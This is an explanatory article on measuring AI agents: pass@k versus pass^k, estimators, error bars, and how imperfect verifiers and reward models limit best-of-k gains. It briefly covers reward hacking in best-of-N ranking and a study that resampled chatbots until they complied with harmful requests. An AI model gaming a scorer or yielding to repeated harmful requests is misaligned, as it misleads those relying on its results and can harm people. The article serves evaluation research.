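# Solving a task once in many attempts and solving it reliably: best-of-k capability and single-attempt reliability in AI agents

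## What one success in several attempts shows

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a company database. When a passenger asks to change a flight, for example, an airline's agent looks up the booking, checks the fare rules, searches for seats and rewrites the reservation. The same agent can handle a request correctly on Monday and get the same request wrong on Tuesday. Testers therefore often run an agent several times on each task. Some report the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded, and others report the share on which every run did. For the same agent, the first figure can be close to 100% while the second is close to zero.

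An *attempt*, or trial, is one complete run of an agent on a task, starting with the same instructions and files each time and no memory of earlier runs. It succeeds if the end result is right, whatever the agent's last message says. In an example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, a booking agent finishes with "Your flight has been booked", but the attempt succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. "Agent" here means the model together with the software that passes its output to the tools and returns the results, because a test always measures both together.

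### Why two attempts come out differently

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called "temperature" controls how widely the draw ranges. Developers can turn off this random draw by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token.

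Attempts still differ at temperature 0. A server handles many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. With a different batch size, the machine may add the same numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding determines which one the model outputs. Simon Willison, a software developer, highlights this varying load as the main cause in his account of work by the company Thinking Machines Lab. Engineers can force identical outputs, but doing so slowed inference by about 34% on average in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

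A one-token difference between attempts can grow, because the model computes each new token from the text so far. In an agent, that difference can also change which command runs and what it returns. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at repairing real faults in open-source software. Pairs of attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the run. For one agent, the median divergence came at the fifth token at its normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0.

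In one of their cases, two attempts at temperature 0 to add a small feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites, matched for the first 93 tokens. Then the agent planned to search for a particular piece of code in one attempt and to look through the Django source in the other. In the first, it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

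Runs have more chances to diverge on longer tasks. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 out of 1 in one run and 0.10 in another. Scores varied most on tasks that spanned several applications and least on simple operations within a single application.

The agent's surroundings also change between attempts. Web pages load late, pop-ups appear, and customers phrase the same request in different ways. The test machine can affect the result too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on a benchmark of terminal tasks differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

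How much outcomes vary between attempts needs to be measured for each agent and each kind of work. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra varied little over five attempts at each of 50 desktop tasks. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two in four of the five attempts, and six never, so an agent like this gains almost nothing from a retry. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports much more variation. On average over four tasks, 42% of the agent configurations finished the task in some runs but not in others, and the share ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task.

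### Three numbers for one agent

*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025) gives an invented example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, every attempt has the same chance of success, and no attempt affects another. Three attempts at the same request then give three figures.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | one attempt succeeds | 0.7 | 70% |
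| pass@3 | at least one of three attempts succeeds | 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 97.3% |
| pass^3 ("pass hat three") | all three attempts succeed | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 34.3% |

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. With a single attempt, both equal pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, so this agent has a pass@10 above 99.99% and a pass^10 of 2.8%. A benchmark averages each measure over its tasks. Because tasks differ in difficulty, the average for one attempt is not enough to calculate the averages for k attempts.

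The gap between pass@3 and pass^3, 63 percentage points here, is the chance that at least one of the three attempts is right and at least one is wrong. In those cases, someone has to tell the right attempts from the wrong ones.

The right figure depends on who needs it. Pass@1 is the figure for a passenger who makes one request and faces a 30% risk of a botched booking. An engineer who can try three times, and will know which try worked, can use pass@3. An operator who wants the agent to handle a given request correctly every time it comes in needs pass^3. Anthropic similarly suggests that developers use pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect consistency.

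The low figure is as easy to misread as the high one. Based on this agent's pass@1, about 300 out of 1,000 separate airline customers would need human help. Schmid warns that more than half might need it, but that warning uses the 65.7% chance that at least one of three requests goes wrong. Needing human help for 300 customers is still bad for an airline, and that is the figure to use when planning staffing.

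Pass@k measures *capability*, or what an agent can do in at least some attempts. *Reliability* is how consistently it does a task correctly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be dependable within its limits. They score one component of reliability, the consistency of outcomes on each task, as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds. The flight agent gets 0.16. An agent that always fails also gets 1, because its outcome never varies, so the score is of little use to a customer without the success rate.

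If the check that marked it correct is sound, one success in several attempts shows that the agent can solve the task, which may be enough for a programmer who needs one working repair. It does not show how often the agent would succeed again, or whether anyone could have picked out the correct attempt without knowing the answer. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) compare agents with aircraft, which nobody trusts after a single flight, but they overstate the case when they write that a single correct output "proves nothing".

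### Who picks the good attempt

Pass@k became a standard measure through research on code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took the measure from an earlier paper and improved how it is estimated. They tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 short programming problems, with an average of about eight unit tests per problem. Unit tests are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check what it returns. Codex did not see these tests. The researchers ran them on every sample the model produced and counted a problem as solved if any sample passed.

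Three years later, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, which tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules, some of which forbid what the customer wants. The benchmark's software grades the agent by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct end state and checking that the customer received the necessary information. Yao and colleagues saw pass@k as suited to tasks such as coding, where good tests exist and more attempts can discover a solution. A company serving very many customers needs the same request to be handled correctly each time, so they designed pass^k to count only the tasks on which all k attempts succeed.

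Chen and colleagues described pass@k as taking the best of k samples, chosen by "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". The general term for using the true answer or the hidden grading tests to pick the successful attempt is *oracle selection*. A benchmark's makers can do this because they wrote the answer key. Chen and colleagues gave autocomplete as a counterexample, where a programmer types a few lines and wants one suggestion back. No unit tests exist for code that the programmer is still writing, and a list of 100 candidates would be useless.

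Outside a benchmark, the oracle has to be replaced by a *verifier*, which judges attempts without the true answer. It can be a set of tests the user already has, a second model that scores the results, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or a person. Suppose the flight agent makes three attempts in three copies of the reservation system. If one of the three results is picked blindly, the chance that it is right is 70%, the same as for a single attempt, so the airline pays for three attempts without any gain in reliability. A perfect verifier would raise the chance to 97.3%, but no higher, because all three attempts fail in the remaining 2.7% of cases. Real verifiers usually fall between these two figures, though one that tends to pick wrong answers can do worse than the blind pick.

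### When extra attempts help a user

Running k attempts and keeping the best one goes by the name *best-of-k*. It helps a user only under three conditions:

1. The user can discard failed attempts without harm.
2. The extra attempts are affordable.
3. Something can recognise the good attempt.

A code patch (a proposed change to a program) can meet all three conditions. The agent works on a copy of the code, so a bad patch can be deleted without affecting the original. Cursor (2026), which makes a code editor with built-in agents, sells a feature that works this way. A user types one command, several models attempt the same task in separate copies of the project, and the main copy doesn't change until the user applies a result. One of the agents comments on the candidates to help the user choose. Users' replies to the announcement show that meeting the conditions takes engineering work even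 here. Several complained that setting up the copies was slow and unreliable, and one complained that it used up tokens, which cost money. Another reported that the agent sometimes failed to create the copy and left a mess of changes in the ordinary project folder.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, ran up to ten attempts per task with agents that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. One attempt with the model GPT-5 cost $0.72 on average and took about 15 minutes, so ten cost about $7.20 before any judging. That is cheap for a task that would take a skilled person an hour, but far too expensive for renaming a file. Running the attempts in parallel saves time but not money. The method also needs every attempt to start from the same state, which is simple in a virtual machine that an engineer can copy and reset. Attempts on a person's live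 desktop would interfere with each other, and attempts on separate machines can still interfere if they all log in to the same email account or fill the same shopping cart.

Whether a failure is harmless depends on what the agent did before it failed. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

- Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
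- Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state exactly.
- Booking a ticket is only compensable: the airline may cancel it, but for a fee.
- A settled payment is irreversible.

The scheme was written for users who change their minds halfway through a task, but it fits abandoned attempts just as well. Applying it to the flight example reveals a risk that the arithmetic leaves out. Three attempts on the live reservation system could change one passenger's trip three times, with fees and perhaps a lost seat.

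A refund already paid out fails the first condition, even if it meets the others. Attempts may use few resources, and a good one may be easy to recognise. The refund test that Anthropic outlines checks, among other things, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the amount was at most $100 and that the system lists the refund as processed. If the agent has sent $900 to the wrong person, those checks will catch the error, but they won't recover the money. Even if a second attempt pays the right customer, the company has still lost the $900. Of the 435 works covered in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and have memory, only 27 had any way to undo what an agent had done, and fewer still could reverse a payment or a deletion in the outside world.

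Companies can avoid part of this problem by delaying irreversible steps as long as possible, as Zhai and colleagues suggest. An agent could draft the refund three times, and the payment system would release money only for the draft that a verifier accepts. Failed drafts are then as harmless as failed patches. But if the verifier accepts a wrong draft, the system pays it without another check.

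## The probability of succeeding once and of succeeding every time

The calculations for the flight-rebooking agent apply to any task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts do not affect each other, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Succeeding at least once in many attempts requires a much lower p than succeeding every time. An agent with a p of 5% has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 59. To have a 90% chance of succeeding on all of 10 attempts, an agent needs a p of about 99%.

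An agent's p can vary widely across the tasks in a benchmark. Chen and colleagues show three of their programming problems, which Codex solved with probabilities of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. In ten attempts, Codex would almost certainly solve the first at least once. It would have an 84% chance of solving the second and a 5% chance of solving the third, so pass@10 averages 63% over the three. Putting the average single-attempt rate, 36%, into the formula would give 98.8% instead.

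### Agents with the same average

How much the results can differ depends on how p varies between tasks. In this invented example, agents A and B have the same pass@1.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: p = 0.6 on every task | 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| B: p = 1 on 60 tasks in 100, p = 0 on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C: p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

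A and B would tie on a leaderboard that lists only pass@1. Retrying A helps a lot if someone can recognise a good result, but every result needs checking. Retrying B doesn't help, though an operator who finds out which 60 tasks it can do can rely on it for those. A and B are the extremes for agents with a pass@1 of 60%. Any such agent has a pass@10 between 60% (B) and 99.99% (A), and a pass^10 between 0.6% (A) and 60% (B).

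Two attempts per task can distinguish A from B if there are enough tasks. Pass^2 is the average of p², which equals the square of pass@1 plus the variance of p across tasks. Pass^2 is 36% for A, whose p is the same on every task, and 60% for B.

For agent C, pass^k is 1/(k+1) and pass@k is k/(k+1). Each attempt can be treated as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and succeeding if that number is below p. For agent C, p is also a random number between 0 and 1. All k attempts succeed only if p is the largest of the k + 1 numbers, which has probability 1/(k+1) because each number is equally likely to be the largest. Similarly, all k attempts fail only if p is the smallest, which also has probability 1/(k+1), so at least one attempt succeeds with probability k/(k+1).

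Pass^k measures success on the same task repeated k times, but people often read it as success with k customers in a row. Schmid, for instance, explains pass^3 as the chance of handling three consecutive rebooking requests. This reading is right only if every request is equally hard for the agent. If ten customers bring requests picked at random from the whole range, the chance that all ten get a correct result is 0.6^10, or 0.6%, for both A and B.

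An agent's pass@1 depends on the mix of tasks it is given. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If three quarters of requests are for the harder task, its pass@1 is 35%, but if three quarters are for the easier task, it is 65%.

### Estimating both from a limited number of attempts

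The true value of p is unknown, so a tester runs the agent n times on a task, counts c successes, and estimates pass@k and pass^k from n and c. The obvious approach is to substitute c/n, the observed success rate, for p in the formulas, which gives a plug-in estimate. Schmid calculates pass^k this way.

The standard method works like drawing cards. Write the result of each attempt on a card, and consider every possible hand of k cards out of the n. The estimate of pass@k is the share of hands with at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share with nothing but successes. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n, and C(n, k) = 0 when k is larger than n, the formulas are:

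- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Chen and colleagues introduced the formula for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues introduced the one for pass^k. The documentation of Scorio, a software library for these calculations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in three of five attempts on one task and four of five on another. Each task has ten possible pairs of attempts. On the first task, nine pairs contain at least one success and three contain two. On the second, all ten contain at least one success and six contain two. Averaged over the two tasks, the share of pairs with at least one success (pass@2) is 95%, and the share with two successes (pass^2) is 45%.

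Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they average out to the true value over many repetitions of the whole test. This is because any k different attempts are independent, so the chance that all of them fail is exactly (1 − p)^k. The plug-in estimate amounts to drawing k attempts with replacement, so the same attempt can count several times. Chen and colleagues show that this makes pass@k come out too low, and that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. Results then seem to improve merely because the tester ran more attempts. For pass^k, the plug-in estimate comes out too high.

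An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test, especially when k is close to n. In *AgentWorld*, a simulation framework from PayPal, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) calculate a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent with 8 successes in 10 trials, because only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials contains only successes. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. If p really is 0.8, the true value is also 16.8%, and a ten-attempt test would turn out as follows.

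| Successes in 10 | How often | Unbiased pass^8 | Plug-in pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over many tests | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased formula is correct on average, but in nearly three quarters of tests its estimate is more than 14 percentage points away from the true value of 16.8%. The plug-in formula is exact when a test has 8 successes, but on average it is 12 points too high. So Agarwal and colleagues treat a very noisy estimate as a fact about the agent when they read their 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience.

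Pass@k has the same weakness when success is rare. An agent that fails all 20 of its attempts at a task gets an estimate of zero for every k up to 20, but an agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails all 20 36% of the time. When k equals n, the number of attempts, the estimate for a task can only be 0% or 100%.

Running more than k attempts per task and averaging over many tasks both reduce sampling error. Chen and colleagues ran 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on a different kind of language model, recommends an n of at least two to four times k. It calculates that sampling could cause an error of at most 2 percentage points on a set of 974 programming problems. This maximum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so it would be about 14 points on a benchmark of 20 tasks, and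 an n of two to four times k is too small there.

A Bayesian estimate avoids the jumps. It first assumes, as with agent C, that every value of p is equally likely, then updates on the results. By the formula in Scorio, 8 successes in 10 attempts give a pass^8 of 17.0%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The estimate is reasonable, but a standard deviation this large means that ten attempts reveal little about the probability of eight successes in a row.

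Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) go further in *Don't Pass@k* and want to stop using pass@k to rank models. They ran 11 models 80 times on problems from four mathematics competitions and checked how many attempts each method needed before its ranking settled. On one competition, their Bayesian version of pass@1 needed about 44 attempts on average, and pass@k needed about 70. On two others, the pass@k ranking often never settled. But they measured every method against the ranking by average success over all 80 attempts, which is a ranking by pass@1. The experiment therefore shows that pass@k is a poor way to estimate pass@1, but not which model would do better with ten tries. Agents A and B show that a ranking by success within ten tries can differ from the pass@1 ranking.

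### Why average success keeps climbing slowly

On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails soon becomes very small. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. The average pass@k across a benchmark rises much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that pass@k was often still rising when sampling stopped. For many of the curves, the logarithm of pass@k followed a power law in k, though some fit it poorly.

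Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed the slow climb to tasks with a very small p. They write the pattern as −log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b), with a and b fitted to the data. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is nearly the share of tasks still unsolved, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by about the same factor.

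A rough argument explains this. After k attempts, an agent has probably solved the tasks whose p is well above 1/k, and probably not those whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of tasks with p below 1/k. For agent C, one task in a hundred has a p below 1%, so about 1% of tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts and about 0.1% after 1,000, which corresponds to b = 1. If more tasks have p near zero, b is smaller and the unsolved share falls more slowly. With b at 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut it only by a factor of about three. Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

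They checked this on small language models solving 128 mathematics problems and on repeated attempts to make chatbots comply with 159 harmful requests. On each single problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula for one task predicts. The averages followed a power law, except for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Repeated attempts got that model to comply with every request within the budget, so no request had an extremely small p, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

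Forecasts beyond the number of attempts made need caution. A thousand failures in a row are about as likely if p is one in 100,000 as if p is zero, but given enough further attempts, an agent would probably succeed in the first case and never in the second. If p is zero on some tasks, as for agent B, pass@k levels off below 100% no matter how many attempts the agent makes. Schaeffer and colleagues can forecast the exponent with about a tenth of the usual error by fitting the distribution of p first, but they measured that improvement on synthetic data constructed to follow a power law.

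Pass^k depends on the tasks at the opposite end of the range. By the same rough argument, pass^100 is close to the share of tasks that the agent fails less than once in a hundred attempts. The gains in pass@k at large k add practically nothing to pass^k. For example, a task that an agent solves about once in 5,000 attempts will probably count towards pass@10,000 but adds practically nothing to pass^2.

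### Error bars for repeated runs

A benchmark score is uncertain because the attempts could have gone differently and because the benchmark could have contained other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate these two sources. For M tasks with N attempts each, the variance of the average success rate is

variance of p between tasks / M + average of p(1 − p) / (M × N)

More attempts shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

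Their example has 20 tasks with p drawn evenly from 0 to 1, as for agent C. With 20 attempts at each task, the average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as coming from 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. In theory, even unlimited attempts at 20 such tasks would leave an error of about 6.5 points, while a single attempt at each of 400 different tasks would reduce it to 2.5. For a fixed number of attempts, testing new tasks therefore gives a more precise estimate of pass@1 on a broad kind of work than repeating the same ones. Repeats are still necessary for pass@k and pass^k, which nobody can estimate from one attempt per task without assuming how p is distributed.

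When comparing two agents on one particular benchmark, only the variation between attempts matters, because both agents face the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by running each of their agent setups ten times on the same 500 software repair tasks. The best and worst of a setup's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, a tester needs about 9 runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 2 points, and 36 runs for 1 point, while a single run is enough for 10 points.

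This run-to-run noise also depends on how p varies across tasks. Over 500 tasks, agent A's score would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, while agent B's would not vary at all. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. That is half of what it would be if p were the same on every task, so on many tasks the agent must have almost always succeeded or almost always failed.

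Error bars calculated from the observed success rate can also be zero when the true rate is still uncertain. An agent that succeeds in all ten attempts gets an estimated pass^8 of 100% with a standard error of zero. But as the table of ten-attempt tests shows, an agent with a p of only 0.8 succeeds in all ten attempts 11% of the time.

### What the formulas assume

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if attempts are independent and p stays the same. The n in the estimators must also count complete attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using the number of test cases for a single submission instead. A program that passes eight of its ten tests is one failed attempt and gives no information about the next attempt.

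Attempts that share a cause of failure are not independent. Suppose a booking tool is down one day in ten, so that every attempt on that day fails, and p is two thirds on all other days. Pass@1 over the year is 60%, the same as for agent A. Ten attempts on one day have a 90% chance of at least one success, rather than the 99.99% that the formula gives for p = 0.6. Spreading the ten attempts over ten separate days would bring the chance back to 99.99%. Retries that build on each other are not independent either. An agent that reads the error messages from its last attempt may have a better chance on the next one, or may repeat the same mistake. Milletarì and Kundu leave such dependent runs to future work.

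Conditions in a test are also more stable than in real use. In τ-bench, the customer's instructions and the database's behaviour are the same in every trial, and only the wording of the conversation varies. Its pass^k therefore measures how consistently an agent succeeds when customers phrase a request differently, but not when the refund policy changes or a server is slow.

Two published figures for the same model can come from different settings. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8, since more varied samples raise the chance that one of them is right. If a developer quotes the best figure for each k, a user who runs the agent with either configuration will not get both results.

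## How verifier errors limit what extra attempts can gain

A user gets the full benefit of pass@k only with a perfect verifier. Real verifiers reject some correct attempts and accept some wrong ones. The wrong attempts they accept, called false positives, limit accuracy no matter how many attempts the agent makes.

Suppose an agent keeps trying until a verifier accepts an attempt, and the user gets that result. Each attempt is right with probability p. The verifier accepts a right attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that the accepted result is right is therefore

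pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The formula does not include the number of attempts because each retry is a fresh draw with the same probabilities. An attempt accepted on the fiftieth try is therefore no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula from Bayes' rule and gives the average number of attempts as 1 / (pt + (1 − p)f).

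If p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then 30 of 100 attempts are right and 70 are wrong. The verifier accepts 27 of the right attempts and 7 of the wrong ones, so 27 of the 34 accepted attempts (79%) are right. The table shows what the user gets if the operator gives up after a fixed number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | pass@k | Right result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 7% | 66% |
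| 3 | 65.7% | 56.6% | 14.7% | 28.7% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 78.2% | 20.3% | 1.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 79.4% | 20.6% | 0% |

Reaching 99% accuracy takes a far better verifier. The odds that an accepted result is right are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f. In this example, the agent starts with odds of 3 to 7, and the verifier multiplies them by 9. Odds of 99 to 1 need a multiplier of 231, so if t stays at 90%, f has to fall from 10% to about 0.4%. Raising t to 100%, so that the verifier accepts every right attempt, would only bring accuracy to 81%, because rejecting a right attempt just leads to another try.

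The rarer success is, the lower f has to be. If an agent solves a task once in 5,000 attempts, the verifier can accept at most about two in every million wrong attempts if 99% of the attempts it accepts are to be correct. A user whose verifier is good but makes more errors than this therefore can't benefit from gains in pass@k at very large k.

Extra attempts can still improve accuracy indirectly, by making it practical to use a stricter verifier. Many verifiers produce a score, and the operator sets the minimum score for acceptance. If a stricter threshold cut t to 30% and f to 0.13%, the agent in the example would reach 99% accuracy, at an average of 11 attempts instead of 3. Whether such a threshold exists depends on how the verifier scores the most convincing wrong attempts. Dorner and colleagues prove that early results don't reveal whether it exists. Two verifiers can give the same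 accuracy over the first few attempts and then diverge, as two of theirs did on a school mathematics problem.

### Why retries can lower accuracy

Retries don't change the accuracy of accepted results on a single task, but they can lower it on a mixture of tasks. Suppose an agent is given 1,000 easy tasks with p = 0.9 and 1,000 hard ones with p = 0.01, and the verifier again has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

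| Attempts allowed per task | Right results | Wrong results | No result | Accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 819 | 109 | 1,072 | 88% |
| 2 | 973 | 199 | 828 | 83% |
| 3 | 1,006 | 278 | 716 | 78% |
| No limit | 1,071 | 929 | 0 | 54% |

The verifier accepts most easy tasks on the first or second attempt, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks. The probability that a randomly chosen task is hard rises from 50% before the first attempt to 83% after one rejection and 96% after two. On hard tasks, the verifier accepts 11 wrong results for every right one.

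Retries never reduce the number of right results, which rises from 819 to 1,071, so they are harmful only if wrong results are harmful. The second attempt adds 154 right results and 90 wrong ones, and the third adds 33 right and 79 wrong. If a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does eight times as much, it is best not to attempt the tasks at all.

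### The evidence from programming tests

This argument comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They tested it on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems on which Chen and colleagues had measured Codex, and MBPP, a similar set of simple tasks. Both have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many additional tests. The original tests acted as the verifier, and the extended tests determined whether a solution was really right. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

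One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A solution by the model CodeGen-6B returned them but cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, and failed the extended ones.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the original tests. This held across several model families, from small open models to GPT-4o. For some weaker models, the passing solutions were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries against those tests would let those models match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in this part of the analysis, more than a tenth of the passing solutions were wrong.

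Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for false positives. A right solution earned 1 point, no solution earned 0, and a wrong solution that passed the tests lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. They shuffled the 200 solutions per task 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every limit on attempts. The reward ignored computation, so only false positives could make another attempt lower the average. The best limit was often below 10. With a 4-point penalty, it was 5 or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, and with a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

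They explain the low limits by the same mechanism as in the example of easy and hard tasks. Most HumanEval tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. For Llama 3.1 8B, they put 58% of tasks in an easy group with an average p of 0.87 and the rest in a hard group with a p of 0.13. The tests accepted about a quarter of wrong solutions. With those numbers, the best limit is at most three attempts.

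The low limits on attempts do not carry over to every model or use. For the Code Llama and Command families, false positives rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, so the best limit was much higher when wrong solutions did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also chose the penalty for a wrong solution rather than measuring what a bug costs a real company. People wrote the tests, which rejected no correct solutions. Tests that a model writes for itself could do better or worse.

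Later work supports the ceiling but complicates the comparison between weak and strong models. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the same HumanEval and MBPP data and ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The share of wrong solutions that passed the tests rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of passing solutions that were wrong.

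Both findings can be true. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are harder to catch. For example, if the strong model has a p of 0.9 and an f of 31%, the weak one has a p of 0.1 and an f of 1.5%, and the tests accept every right solution, then accepted solutions are right 97% of the time for the strong model and 88% for the weak one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that the share of wrong answers among accepted ones falls as p rises, but the proof holds f constant, and in Iyengar's data f rises too.

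*Variation in Verification* (2025) offers an explanation for the rise, based on an experiment in which 15 models judged one another's answers. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot. Strong models tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake, and the judges accepted it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic with manual grading. Accuracy generally rose with the number of attempts under both methods, but the gap between them persisted, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

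### Picking the top score

A verifier that only accepts or rejects can reject every attempt and leave the user with no result. Many systems instead rank the attempts with a scoring model, often called a reward model, and return the one with the highest score. Ranking always produces a result, even when every attempt is wrong.

Ranking also makes the scorer's rare mistakes matter more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose one attempt in 500 is wrong but gets a nearly perfect score because of a flaw in the scoring model. The chance of getting at least one such attempt is 1% among 5 attempts and 86% among 1,000, and that attempt is then likely to be ranked first. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, but it can happen even if the agent isn't trying to fool anyone, because choosing the highest of many imperfect scores favours attempts whose scores are too high.

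Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada work out when this makes accuracy fall, in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026). Ranking succeeds if the best-scoring right attempt beats the best-scoring wrong one. With few attempts, the average scores matter most. With many, the spread matters more, because the highest of many draws comes from the far end of the distribution. If scores follow bell curves, and right attempts score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the wrong attempts catch up at roughly

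n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

For example, suppose the scores of right attempts have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of wrong attempts have a mean of 0. If the wrong scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the highest wrong score matches the highest right score at about 7 attempts. If their standard deviation is 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 attempts. A modest change in the scoring model can therefore determine whether making 100 attempts helps or hurts.

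Yano and colleagues checked this by running six reward models on Brown and colleagues' samples. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. When the reward models ranked the answers, accuracy often rose more slowly than pass@k, levelled off or fell as the number of samples grew. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same effect in robot control, where choosing from more candidate actions increasingly led to picking ones with overestimated scores. Picking a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped modestly.

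Another approach, majority voting, ignores scores and returns the most common answer. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove that both majority voting and ranking by score can fail however many attempts the agent makes. Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and more attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win. Weighting the votes by score doesn't always solve this, even if the scores are perfect. For ranking, they prove a lower bound on how far the expected result falls short of the right answer in the worst case. The bound grows with the square root of N × ε², where N is the number of attempts and ε² is the scoring model's mean squared error, so quadrupling the attempts doubles the bound until it reaches a constant.

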